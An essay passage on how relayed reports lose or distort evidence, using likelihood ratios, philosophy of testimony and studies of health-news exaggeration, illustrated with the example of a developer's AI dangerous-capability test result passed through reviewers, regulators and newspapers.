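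Repetition can therefore restore nearly all the evidence that relaying removed, but it cannot raise the strength of that evidence above 18. Even if a thousand newspapers established beyond doubt what result the developer published, the test would still give a false "below" for one dangerous model in twenty.

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 can obscure this. As *Grading the Narrators* states it, if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The newspapers each independently reported what the system card contained, not whether the model was dangerous, so the theorem applies only to their agreement about the card's contents.

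Three independent tests would provide much stronger evidence because their ratios multiply. For someone who sees the results directly, the combined ratio would be 18³, or 5,832. If each result reached the reader through a different newspaper of the usual quality, it would still be about 742. From the headlines alone, a reader can't tell whether three reports of "below" are worth 742 or 18.

Having different people run tests does not make the tests independent. In a footnote on medical testing, D'Agostini remarks that a second analysis is not independent merely because another laboratory does it, and that the principle of measurement must also be independent. If three organisations ask a model the same questions, they will all miss any ability that those questions don't bring out.

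The value of a second report about the same event depends on how much doubt the first one left. *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (2013) illustrates this with testimony from the trial of Sacco and Vanzetti, two Italian anarchists convicted of murder in Massachusetts in 1921. Anyone who found the witness Pelser perfectly credible would already believe that Sacco was at the scene, so testimony from another witness, Wade, would add nothing. With the three newspapers, the second report multiplies the ratio by 1.9, and the third by only 1.05.

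An unreliable second report can still be useful, however. If the first newspaper errs one time in twenty and the second errs one time in five, their agreement raises the ratio from 9.1 to 14.4. Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch report in *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses* that a substantial number of lay people misjudge the value of further reports, particularly when the first report is very reliable and the later ones are less so. Some theorists of argument have deliberately adopted a rule that makes a similar mistake, valuing a set of independent witnesses at the strength of the best one. Under this rule, which Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado reject, thousands of slightly less reliable witnesses would add nothing.

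### Counting the same test twice

Treating repeats as new evidence is the more dangerous error with safety claims. A reader who starts at odds of 1 to 9 and hears of one "below" result with a likelihood ratio of 18 should end at a probability of 67%. Counting that result twice raises the ratio to 324 and the probability to 97%.

Repeats can be hard to recognise because they need not use the same words. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* distinguishes witnesses who testify to the same event from witnesses whose testimony overlaps in a less obvious way. If we already believe that the defendant was at the scene, hearing that somebody found his coat there adds little. Similarly, if one article reports that a model is "below the threshold" and another gives the low score that led to this verdict, a reader could easily mistake them for two separate findings.

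The same research found that people double-counted redundant testimony when they judged a large body of evidence as a whole, but not when they answered questions about its logical details one at a time. This suggests that asking "what is this report based on?" about each report separately may prevent much of the double-counting.

Later experiments are more discouraging, though I think the task in one of them was hard. In *Shared Evidence*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2019) had 196 people play a doctor diagnosing a disease from laboratory technicians' reports. A biomarker in a cell sample pointed to the disease, with a 90% hit rate and 10% false positives, and each technician detected the biomarker with an 80% hit rate and 20% false positives. For some participants, the second technician examined the same sample as the first, and for others a new one. Participants' estimates of the patient's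 chance of having the disease showed no sensitivity to this difference.

By my calculation, two positive reports should have raised a participant's estimate from 50% to about 85% if the technicians examined the same sample, and to about 89% if they examined different ones. Participants generally changed their estimates less than they should have. They may have understood that sharing a sample mattered without knowing how much.

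Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, measured which second opinions people prefer and how much those opinions change their beliefs. Their 465 participants investigated a warehouse fire and read an expert's report that it was arson. Offered a second opinion, most preferred an expert who hadn't seen the first report to one who had. The preference largely disappeared when both experts came from different companies and examined different evidence. But after reading the second reports, participants changed their beliefs by about the same amount for either expert. The study's design may partly explain this, since everybody read both reports and had to imagine they hadn't seen the other when judging the independent one.

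Circular reporting can also lead people to count the same evidence twice. The regulator repeats the developer's result, a newspaper repeats the regulator, and the developer's next publication cites the newspaper as outside confirmation. By the figures in the table, a report that has been through three relays has a ratio of 4.6. If the developer's staff treat it as new evidence, they will multiply their own ratio of 18 by 4.6 and get 83, though nobody has run another test. They can repeat the error after the next round of coverage.

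A simple way to untangle such a loop is to draw a diagram with a separate entry for each dated statement rather than each organisation. The developer's statement in March then leads to the newspaper's in April, which leads to the developer's in June, and no arrow points back to an earlier statement. The diagram also shows that all three statements trace back to one test. Outsiders rarely know enough to draw it. Pilditch and colleagues note that computer simulations of how opinion spreads through a network usually assume, falsely, that each person's contacts are independent of one another, so the simulated people reach more extreme beliefs than their evidence justifies.

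Even reports with separate origins can't always be combined. Tillers describes two lines of evidence about an accident that may point to the same culprit. But one has force only if the accident happened at one time, and the other only if it happened at a different time, so a reader has to choose between them. Safety claims can conflict in the same way. If one reviewer clears a model because it lacks dangerous knowledge, and another clears it because it has the knowledge but reliably refuses to share it, at least one of them is wrong about the model, so a reader should not multiply their ratios as if they agreed.

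### Doubts about the relay itself

All these calculations assume that the reader knows t and f, which readers seldom do. A relay could publish its own error rates, but readers would then have to assess that claim too. Lund and Iyer (2022) make the same argument in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* about the likelihood ratios that experts state in court.

A reader who is unsure about a single relay can average over the possibilities. Suppose they think a newspaper is 90% likely to copy results faithfully and 10% likely to print "below" regardless of the result. The averages are t = 1 and f = 0.1, the same as for the eager relay, so the newspaper cuts the likelihood ratio from 18 to 6.3. With several relays, it matters whether the reader doubts each one separately or has a single doubt that covers them all, for example because they have the same owner.

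| Arrangement | A separate doubt about each relay | One doubt common to all three |
|---|---|---|
| Three relays in a line | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Three relays that each read the system card, and agree | 17.7 | 6.3 |

Hume's printers belong in the top right of this table, where a shared doubt counts only once however long the line is. In the bottom right, sharing the doubt is a weakness. If all three newspapers are faithful or all three are worthless, their agreement is no evidence of which, so the second and third add nothing to the first.

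A similar issue arises with tests, where the usual advice to vary one's evidence can be wrong. Bovens and Hartmann showed in 2003, as Pilditch and colleagues recount, that repeating a test with the same device is sometimes better than using a second device. Suppose a test is either perfect or worthless, and that a worthless test gives "below" at random one time in five. If a reader thinks each test has only a 20% chance of being perfect, two "below" results have a likelihood ratio of about 7.3 if they come from the same test and about 5.1 if they come from different tests. Repeating the same test is better here because getting the same answer twice is some evidence that the test isn't producing answers at random. If the reader is instead 80% sure that each test is perfect, the ratios are 101 for the same test and 441 for different ones, so using different tests is much better.

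I doubt that repetition helps many safety tests, because it only works if a bad test's results are random. If a worthless test always gives "below", repeating it adds nothing, and the ratio is still 1.25 after a hundred runs. A test whose prompts are too weak to draw out a dangerous ability is likely to fail in this way, since the same prompts will miss it again.

### When dependent reports are worth more

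So far, dependence between reports has mostly made them worth less. *Dependencies in evidential reports* (Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) proves that it can also make them worth more, when a reader has heard only some of the reports or when the reports conflict.

The easier case to see is the one where the reader hears only some of the reports. Suppose the reviewer runs its own independent test, as good as the developer's, and has also read the developer's result. It reports "below" only if both tests came out below. For a reader who hears only from the reviewer, that report has a ratio of 324. If the reviewer had not known the developer's result, its report would have had a ratio of 18, so depending on the developer makes the report more informative. This advantage disappears if the reader also hears the developer's "below", because the total is then 324 in both cases.

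When reports conflict, a reviewer who has read a favourable result and still disagrees presumably has strong grounds for doing so, whereas one who had not read it might have changed their mind after seeing it. This doesn't hold for a reviewer who disagrees out of habit or stands to gain from a scandal. Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues also found that lay people accept the assumptions behind these advantages but fail to draw the conclusion when they judge probabilities.

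Things get harder when somebody merges the reports before we see them. *The problem of dependency* has an example about a storm. A weather forecast is right 80% of the time, and two friends, Alex and Jessie, each pass on what they heard with some errors. We begin at 50%. Hearing from Alex that a storm is coming takes us to 68%. Hearing the same from Jessie takes us to 76% if they both heard one forecast, and to 82% if they heard two separate ones. (If they heard the same one, no number of further friends could take us past 80%.)

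Now suppose we hear only from Danny, who has spoken to both. He predicts a storm with probability 70% if both friends did, 50% if they disagreed and 30% if neither did. If he predicts a storm, our probability of one is about 57%, whether or not Alex and Jessie heard the same forecast. Pilditch and colleagues conclude that we cannot use the standard Bayesian tools to work out how much the dependence between the friends should matter when we hear from them only through someone like Danny. They attribute the equal results to having given Danny the same probabilities in both cases.

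I don't think that explanation is right. The results are equal because Danny's chance of predicting a storm rises by 20 points for each friend who predicts one. Only the average number of such friends then affects how often he predicts a storm, and sharing a forecast doesn't change that average. If Danny instead predicted a storm exactly when both friends did, his prediction would put the probability of a storm at 76% with a shared forecast and 82% with separate ones. The dependence between his friends would then affect the result, even though his habits were the same in both cases.

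Their broader point still holds after this correction. The calculation requires a description of how Danny actually combines what he hears, and it doesn't show how he ought to combine it. A regulator who writes that "three external reviews found the model below the threshold" is in Danny's position. To judge how much evidence that sentence provides, a reader would have to find out whether the reviews relied on the same test and what the regulator would have written if one of them had disagreed.

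## Can a long chain of testimony still give knowledge?

Likelihood ratios fall as relays garble a report, but that doesn't settle whether the last person in the chain knows what was reported. Most people would say they know that the earth is round. Pritchard (2004), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, points out that nearly all of them learned this from other people, and that even those who have seen photographs from space rely on someone's word that the photographs were taken there. If every retelling destroyed knowledge, we would know very little science, history or geography.

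Partly to avoid that result, many philosophers hold that testimony can pass knowledge on. This is the transmission view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides it into two theses:

- Necessity: a hearer knows something on the basis of a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it too.
- Sufficiency: if the speaker knows it, and the hearer believes it on the basis of the speaker's testimony and has no undefeated defeater, then the hearer comes to know it too.

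A defeater is a reason to think that the testimony is false or unreliable, and it is undefeated if nothing else cancels it.

Suppose Gretchen sees that the bakery is closed. She tells Bill, Bill tells Carly, Carly tells Donald, and Donald tells Erin. By the necessity thesis, if Carly doesn't know that the bakery is closed, neither Donald nor Erin can come to know it through her. By the sufficiency thesis, if Gretchen knows and nobody along the way has a reason for doubt, Erin knows too, and so would the five-hundredth person in the chain. According to an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, testimony depends on sources such as perception and memory, which do not depend on it, so someone still has to find out in another way first.

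### Burge's comparison with memory

The philosopher Tyler Burge defended preservation in the 1990s by comparing testimony with memory. A mathematician working through a long proof establishes a result on the first page and uses it on the ninth. She relies on her memory to do this, but the proof does not include the premise that her memory is reliable. Burge calls such a process "purely preservative". Malmgren (2006) explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* that the process neither adds to nor weakens the support for a belief.

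Burge thinks that ordinary conversation can do the same between two people. If the mathematician tells you her theorem, your belief can have the full support of her proof, even though you have never seen it. She must have that support herself, you must be entitled to rely on your understanding of her words and on her being a rational source, and you must have no defeater. Malmgren notes that, as a side effect, you may have only what Burge calls an entitlement, which is support you need not be able to state or even understand, whereas the mathematician has reasons she could give if asked.

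According to *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998), Burge also holds that the force of a belief preserved in this way is independent of how reliable the process is. This is compatible with relays weakening a report, because Burge is describing what a hearer has when communication goes well. A likelihood ratio also takes in the times when somebody misheard or made something up, because the hearer can't tell those from the times when communication went well. So Erin could have everything Gretchen had and still be unwise to bet as much on it.

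Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, object that hearing somebody speak does more than convey a thought. A diagram may help a student see why Pythagoras's theorem is true, and if the student later learns that the diagram was a hallucination, the reasoning still holds. But if Mary tells Ben that there is a stop sign on the corner, and Ben then gets evidence that he hallucinated the conversation, he loses his justification, because Mary's saying so was part of his reason for believing it.

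They direct this at Burge's further claim that testimony can give a priori knowledge, which is knowledge whose support does not depend on the senses, but it also matters for chains. If they are right, Erin's belief depends on Donald having spoken and on her having heard him correctly, neither of which Gretchen needed. Every link adds a new way to be wrong, even when nothing goes wrong. Malmgren also rejects the comparison between memory and testimony, and thinks that memory may be purely preservative while testimony is not.

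The comparison also assumes that the final hearer receives the same thought that the original speaker expressed. *Testimonial knowledge and content preservation* (2023) argues that philosophers rely too heavily on this assumption, which most work on testimony shares. "The bakery is closed" can mean that it has shut for the day or gone out of business. If Gretchen means the first and Erin understands the second, Erin gains no knowledge from Gretchen, even if everyone in the chain repeats the sentence word for word.

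### The teacher who does not believe her lesson

Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample challenges the necessity thesis. Stella, a teacher, has read the textbooks on evolution, but her creationist commitments prevent her from believing that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She teaches it to her fourth-grade class anyway, and the children believe her. Lackey concludes that the children know it even though Stella doesn't, since knowing something requires believing it.

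A defender can deny that the children know. Perhaps Stella would have taught anything the school assigned, so the children were merely lucky in their school's choice of textbook. But many teachers who believe what they teach would also teach whatever they were assigned, and it would be strange if their pupils gained no knowledge from them.

A more modest reply is to weaken the thesis. Perhaps not every speaker has to know, as long as someone earlier in the chain found the thing out without relying on testimony, as the biologists behind Stella's textbook did. This weaker principle fits most chains, but it may not fit all of them. Suppose a creationist teacher digs up a fossil showing that ancient humans lived nearby, refuses to believe it, and dutifully tells the class what the fossil shows. If the pupils now know that ancient humans lived nearby, the principle is false, because nobody earlier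 in the chain knew it.

John Greco, who defends transmission, distinguishes it from generating knowledge. People generate knowledge when they work something out from evidence, which can include a speaker's words, as when a detective draws a conclusion from a suspect's remark. Transmission is a joint achievement in which a speaker shares what she knows with a hearer who relies on her for it. The hearer may have to do some work, such as judging whom to trust, but doesn't have to repeat the speaker's inquiry. Greco argues that we need both transmission and generation to account for all the knowledge we think we have.

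With this distinction, a defender of the necessity thesis can grant that the fossil teacher's pupils know, and say that they generated their knowledge from evidence that included the teacher's words. The thesis then applies only to transmitted knowledge. This answers the counterexample but makes the thesis much less informative. If Carly passes on the news about the bakery without believing it, the thesis no longer implies that Erin doesn't know it, only that if she does, her knowledge wasn't transmitted.

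In Lackey's case against the sufficiency thesis, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin says. Kevin truthfully tells Quinn that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn has no reason to doubt it, but he would have believed it even with massive evidence that Kevin was lying, so Lackey denies that he knows it. Someone like Quinn could still be a good link in the chain. If Kevin is reliable and Quinn repeats him accurately, the next person hears the truth as often as Quinn did. Quinn's and Stella's statements can be reliable even when their beliefs, or the way they formed them, fall short of the standard for knowledge.

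### What a fifth-hand hearer needs

Philosophers disagree about whether Erin needs reasons to trust everyone in the chain, only Donald, or nobody. Reductionists, who follow Hume, think hearers need evidence that a speaker is reliable. Non-reductionists, who follow the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, think hearers can trust a speaker without such evidence.

A global reductionist would ask Erin for grounds to think that testimony in general is reliable, but even if she had them, they would be little help here. Critics of the position object that testimony is not a single category, since people are far more reliable about their own taste in music than about politics. Sorting testimony by how many people it has passed through seems at least as good as sorting it by subject. Erin could infer little about fifth-hand stories from a good record for first-hand reports.

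Local reductionists hold that a hearer needs reasons to trust the particular speaker on the particular occasion, so Erin needs reasons to trust Donald about the bakery. Donald has never been near it, so he is reliable about it if he repeats only what he hears from people who are usually right. Erin's reasons must therefore cover his choice of sources, though she need not have heard of Carly or Bill. If she has often checked the news that Donald passes on from others, and it has usually been true, this record covers the chain behind him as well. A record of his own eyewitness reports would not be enough, because it wouldn't show how well he chooses his sources.

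Separate reasons to trust every link would be much harder to get. Erin would probably have to ask somebody about Bill, and as Pritchard observes, supporting one piece of testimony with another only moves the question back. The support is then circular or never ends. Pritchard's definition of local reductionism still permits such support, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition requires reasons that do not themselves come from testimony. If knowledge required such reasons for every link, nobody would know anything about ancient history.

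A non-reductionist doesn't require Erin to have reasons to trust any of the four, only to have no undefeated defeater. Some add that she must watch for one. The length of the chain can still count against her, because she has a defeater if she learns that the story is fifth-hand and knows that such stories often go wrong. The two camps therefore differ most sharply over a hearer who has no idea how many people a story has passed through. A reductionist thinks she lacks reasons she needs, but on the non-reductionist view her ignorance may be why she is free to believe the story.

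Lackey's position combines parts of both views. The hearer needs enough reason that relying on the speaker is not irrational, and the speaker must actually be reliable. This suits a long chain better than either view alone. Erin needs only modest reasons of her own, because the reliability of people she has never met provides the rest of the support, even if she can't vouch for them. But this also means she can fail to know because Bill, whom she has never heard of, was careless.

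### Knowing and being well justified

On the usual understanding, Erin either knows that the bakery is closed or doesn't, but she can be more or less justified in believing it. So her justification could weaken at every link in the chain, and she could still know that the bakery is closed.

Suppose that knowing something required it to be at least 90% probable. (Few philosophers would accept this threshold, since you can be more than 99.9% sure that your ticket in a huge lottery will lose and arguably still not know it.) Suppose also that Gretchen's observation and each retelling are accurate 99 times in 100, and that errors are independent and never cancel. Erin, who is four retellings away from Gretchen, can be about 95% sure. The figure is 90.4% after nine retellings and 89.5% after ten, so the person who hears the tenth retelling doesn't know, although the speaker does.

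That looks like a counterexample to the sufficiency thesis, and it would arise somewhere in the chain whatever the required figure was. A defender could follow Burge and deny that the support weakens. Or she could say that people that far down the chain always have a defeater, but this is hard to believe of someone who thinks the story is first-hand. It seems more sensible to accept that the thesis is nearly true of any one conversation and that the exceptions build up when we apply it hundreds of times.

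If internalists are right that a hearer's justification depends only on reasons available from the hearer's own point of view, justification can also stay the same while knowledge disappears. In *Epistemic Internalism and Testimonial Justification*, Egeland imagines two ten-year-olds, Barry and Larry, at boarding schools that they could not tell apart. The professors at both are honest and teach the same things. What they teach is almost always true at Barry's school but usually false at Larry's, which is in a different environment. Egeland judges that the boys are equally justified but that only Barry's beliefs have much warrant, by which he means whatever turns a true belief into knowledge.

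By this standard, Erin would be just as justified if Carly had invented the whole story. That may be the right way to judge whether Erin is being reasonable, but it means we can't use her justification to measure how well the chain has worked.

### A claim that comes back to its first speaker

If relaying a claim could add justification, the effect should show when the claim travels in a circle. Wright (2016) uses such cases in *Circular testimony* to argue that internalism about testimony is incomplete. In one that Egeland quotes in full, Agatha sees from her house that Jesus College is on fire and phones Francesca. Francesca tells Anna, who doesn't know the college, so Francesca describes the building and where it is. Anna texts the description to Stacy, who works out which building it is, phones Agatha and tells her that Jesus College is on fire. Each of them believes what she hears without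 hesitation.

Wright says that the call doesn't make Agatha's belief any better justified. He compares her with Charlie, who measures a liquid's temperature with a gauge and a screen that both show 19°C. Charlie doesn't know that the screen just copies the gauge.

This is awkward for internalists because, from Agatha's perspective, a friend she trusts has just confirmed what she saw. Egeland accepts that her justification increases, but says that her warrant does not, and that her belief may even rest on a less reliable basis than sight alone. Wright replies that the intuition is broader than this, and that nothing about her position has improved. Egeland answers that it has improved in one way, because she is now even less open to blame for her belief.

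Wright has the stronger argument, that the relays supplied no evidence of a fire. Once Agatha had called Francesca, Stacy would have called Agatha with the same news whether or not the college was burning. Egeland allows Agatha some extra justification, but she would lose it if she asked Stacy where the news came from.

In Wright's second version, each listener considers carefully whether the speaker could be insincere or mistaken before passing the story on. He thinks it may be plausible that Agatha gains something here, because several people using their own judgement might have caught an error. Any gain is probably small. Agatha already knows she was sincere, so she can learn only from her friends' view of whether she was mistaken, and none of them can see the college. Francesca would add something if she would have known about any bonfire planned there that evening and mentioned it, because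 she would then be checking the claim as well as relaying it.

### Doubts that nobody passed on

In another of Lackey's cases, the speaker has a reason for doubt that her hearer lacks. Persia's eye doctor, Eyal, tells her that the drops he has given her will make her sight unreliable for three hours. He is usually right, but this time the drops don't affect her sight. Persia ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park, and later tells her friend Fred, who hears nothing about the drops. Lackey holds that Fred knows there was a badger but Persia doesn't, because Eyal's warning is an undefeated defeater for her.

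The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such cases as "untransmitted defeaters". They directly challenge Burge's account, on which Persia has no support left to preserve once the warning has defeated it. Lackey's verdict is easier to accept given Fred's position. Persia's eyes were working perfectly, he had good reason to trust her, and the only thing he didn't know about was a mistaken warning.

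But that last detail limits what the case can establish. If Eyal had been right about the drops, Persia would have been guessing, and Fred's belief would at best have been true by luck. Stella's case has the same limit, because her doubts about evolution were also mistaken. In both cases the speaker left out a mistaken doubt, and the hearer ended up better placed than the speaker. When a sound doubt is left out, the last hearer may be as confident as Fred, and on an internalist view as well justified, but will lack knowledge because the doubt was about a real fault. Fred can't tell which sort of doubt Persia left out, or even that she left one out.

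Sometimes no single speaker has any doubt, and a doubt would arise only if someone compared their evidence. In another example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two detectives investigate the theft of some curry. Dell has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, and Doris has excellent evidence that Seth did it alone. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief. You seem justified in believing them, especially since they agree. The encyclopedia uses the case against the idea that hearers inherit their speakers' evidence, since the combined evidence would not support the belief. The case also shows how testimony can leave out evidence that matters. If the detectives had told you whom they suspected, you would have seen that at least one of them was wrong, and perhaps wondered whether Steph and Seth had worked together.

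### Who has to defend the claim?

Erin can ask about such doubts only if there is somebody to ask. If a customer challenges her about the bakery, it seems fair for her to reply, "Donald told me, ask him." The assurance view of testimony gives this reply some support. On that view, a speaker who tells you something invites your trust and guarantees that it is true. This guarantee helps to justify your belief, though it is not itself evidence. If Donald has given Erin his guarantee, he has some responsibility to defend the claim.

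It is less clear that Erin can go further back, to Gretchen. An assurance holds only between a speaker and the person addressed. Gretchen assured Bill, and she may never have meant the news to reach Erin. Erin's position towards Gretchen is therefore much like that of Evelyn, an eavesdropper in Lackey's argument against the assurance view. Evelyn overhears a friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open. She judges testimony as well as you do and knows as much about the friend, so her belief seems exactly as well supported as yours, though nobody has assured her of anything. Lackey takes this to show that assurances do not help justify belief. They may still determine who owes whom an explanation. If so, Evelyn's grounds are as good as yours, but nobody is obliged to defend them to her.

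So Erin has to refer the question to Donald, who has to refer it to Carly, and each must remember who told them. Stella's pupils would learn little by asking her, because she could only refer them to a textbook that she thinks is wrong. On Burge's account, tracing the reasons can fail even when nobody has made a mistake, because Erin can receive Gretchen's reasons as an entitlement that Erin cannot put into words. If Bill has forgotten where he heard about the bakery, Erin may still know that it is closed, but neither she nor anyone she can trace could say how Gretchen found out.

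## What do people and language models change when they pass a claim on?

The earlier calculations used invented error rates for the relays, and nobody who passed on the news about the bakery garbled it. Locke gave reasons why real relays distort claims, but he didn't measure the distortion. Health news is a good place to measure it, because each step is recorded in writing. A scientist publishes an article, the university issues a press release about it, and newspapers write stories from the release. Anyone who compares the three texts can see at which step a claim changed.

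### From the journal to the newspaper

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011, with the research articles they described and with 668 related news stories. They counted a text as exaggerated if its advice to readers, its causal claims or its inferences about people from research on animals, cells or simulations went further than the article's. They assessed causal claims only for correlational studies, ranking the wording on a seven-point scale. The claim that drinking wine "might increase" cancer risk ranks above "is associated with" and below "increases".

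Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the earlier study with 348 press releases that the same universities issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015.

| Type of exaggeration | Year of release | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after such a release | News that exaggerated after other releases |
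|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Causal claim | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Causal claim | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Animals to people | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

Most of the exaggeration in these news stories was already in the press releases, though journalists get much of the blame for hyped science. At the 2011 rates, about 105 of the 261 stories on correlational studies overstated the causal claim, and about 75 of those followed a press release that had also overstated it.

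Journalists still strengthened 18% of the causal claims that reached them intact, and 19% of the stories that followed an exaggerated release did not repeat the exaggeration. These changes partly offset each other, so the overall rate of exaggeration rose only from 33% in the releases to 39% in the news. If later relays behaved as these journalists did, the chain formula implies that the rate would level off at just under half (0.18/0.37), even though many individual claims would still change at each relay.

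The results for causal claims and animal research held up in the replication, but the result for advice did not. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the way they defined exaggerated advice is the reason. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible press officer may add that people shouldn't eat too much of it. The coding scheme counts that warning as exaggeration because the journal article didn't include it.

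The scale for causal claims has a similar weakness. Later research found that readers do not consistently distinguish "associated with", "linked to" and "might increase", so some of the changes that coders recorded would not have mattered to readers. When researchers stopped counting those changes, the rates of exaggeration fell, but news stories still tended to exaggerate when press releases did.

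Other studies suggest that exaggeration rates depend on who writes the press release. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, examined releases from scientific journals instead of universities. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, which studied a German medical news site, gives their rates as 23% for advice and 21% for causal claims, below the universities' 40% and 33%. A study of randomised trials that Sumner and colleagues cite found that only four of 41 news stories contained spin that was absent from the scientific article's abstract.

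Exaggerated press releases did not clearly attract more coverage. In the 2011 sample, 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims made the news, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The replication found 57% and 56%. However, a Dutch study found that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to be picked up, so it is still unclear whether exaggeration increases coverage. Bratton and colleagues think much of the exaggeration was unintentional.

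Researchers and press officers said they sometimes described animal studies in human terms to avoid revealing where the animals were kept. Most of the universities later signed an agreement to mention animal research openly, and the share of releases that exaggerated in this way fell from 36% to 21%. The timing suggests that the agreement helped.

Publicity may have helped with causal claims too. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28% of press releases on correlational studies overstated the findings in 2014 and 13% did in 2015, after the first study had received wide attention. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and the fall in exaggerated news was not statistically significant.

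### What happens to caveats

All of these comparisons are observational. A dramatic finding might lead the press officer and the journalist to exaggerate independently, in which case correcting the press release would do little to correct the news. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested this with a randomised trial in *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine press offices sent them 312 press releases before publication. The researchers randomly selected some of these and suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit statement about whether the underlying study could establish cause and effect, or both.

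News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had set out to correct the press release's claims, and in 52% when they had not. For the stories' main claims, the figures were 62% and 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial had little power to detect an effect, because press offices could refuse the suggestions and many releases in the comparison group were already careful. When the researchers ignored the random groups and compared releases by their published wording, headlines matched the evidence for 60% of careful releases and 32% of careless ones. But careful releases may differ from careless ones in other ways, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

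The results for caveats are the most useful for judging a safety claim. According to the published wording, about 20% of news stories included a statement or caveat about cause and effect when the press release had one, and almost none did when it didn't.

A reader can therefore learn very little from the absence of a caveat. About 80% of news stories have no caveat when the release contained one, and nearly 100% have none when it didn't. The likelihood ratio in favour of "the release had no caveat" is only 1/0.8, or about 1.25. In the running example, the newspaper doesn't mention persistent users, but its readers can infer almost nothing from that about whether the developer did. If the reviewer, the regulator and the newspaper each kept one caveat in five, fewer than one in a hundred would reach the newspaper's readers.

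In the trial, journalists picked up press releases with a caveat or causality statement at least as often as those without, so there was no sign that caution puts journalists off, as press offices often assume. The offices also accepted 66 of the 111 such statements that the researchers proposed, so they were often willing to include one that someone else had written.

### Longer chains of people

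The chain from press release to news story is short, and professionals write both. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) had people pass information about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, along chains of ten. As the messages were passed on, they became shorter, less accurate and less similar between chains.

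Participants passed on their sense of how risky triclosan was better than they passed on the facts. They adjusted the message to fit what they already thought, and the adjusted message influenced the next person's judgement. In computer simulations of this process, small biases grew more extreme along the chain, even when the original message contradicted them.

A long chain of Laplace's witnesses ended with almost no information, but a chain like Moussaïd's can end with information about the people who passed the message on. If ten worried people pass on a balanced report about triclosan, the eleventh will probably hear an alarming one and mistake their worry for information about triclosan. If the ten were complacent, the eleventh would probably hear a reassuring report instead.

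Scientists who cite each other can also form a chain, although they could look up the original. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Steven Greenberg (2009) traced one belief about a muscle disease, inclusion body myositis, through 242 papers and 675 citations. The belief was that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and are injured by it. Papers that weakened or contradicted the belief were rarely cited. Papers with no data on the question cited the supporting ones, which made the belief look better established, and in some cases a hypothesis came to be presented as fact through citation alone.

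Even if every citation is accurate, leaving out contrary papers misleads readers, just as the developer did by running five tests and announcing only one. *Micropublications*, which proposes a way to link scientific claims to the data behind them, treats a citation as only a purported summary of the support for a claim, which a reader may need to check against the cited document. It also says Greenberg showed that such distortion is common. A study of one belief can't establish that, but Greenberg's case does show that publishing the original won't keep a claim from changing if the people who cite it don't read it.

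### Inferences without their evidence

An intermediary can leave out most of the evidence for a claim without adding anything false. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described how someone in an organisation draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on the inference without the evidence. March and Simon called this "uncertainty absorption".

Suppose a model would count as dangerous if it answered at least 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the reviewer reports only that the model scored "below the threshold", the regulator can't tell whether it scored 120 or 490, and has to decide how far to trust the reviewer. March and Simon observed that this gives power to whoever first summarises the evidence, because later readers tend to treat the summary as fact.

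Organisations have to leave out some detail when they pass a result on, since no director could read every test transcript. Leaving out detail is different from exaggerating. A reviewer who writes "below the threshold" about a score of 490 has repeated the developer's verdict correctly, so an editor who checked the sentence against it would find nothing to change.

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie suggested that uncertainty about a technology follows a "certainty trough". The people who produce the knowledge are quite uncertain, because they know how the tests were done and what went wrong. People who are committed to the technology but did not produce the knowledge, such as programme managers, are the least uncertain. Opponents and outsiders who distrust the institution are the most uncertain.

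If MacKenzie is right, expressed certainty rises with distance from the work among people who trust the source and falls among those who don't, although neither group has seen the evidence. His "certainty trough" is a sketch based on interviews and documents, so it does not show how large these differences are or how often they occur.

The standard example of such a gap is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated, wrote in his appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

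Feynman described asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would end a shuttle flight. Two engineers put it at about 1 in 200 and the third at about 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that he could not quantify it, then gave 1 in 100,000 when pressed. The shuttles flew 135 missions, and two of them, or about 1 in 68, ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew.

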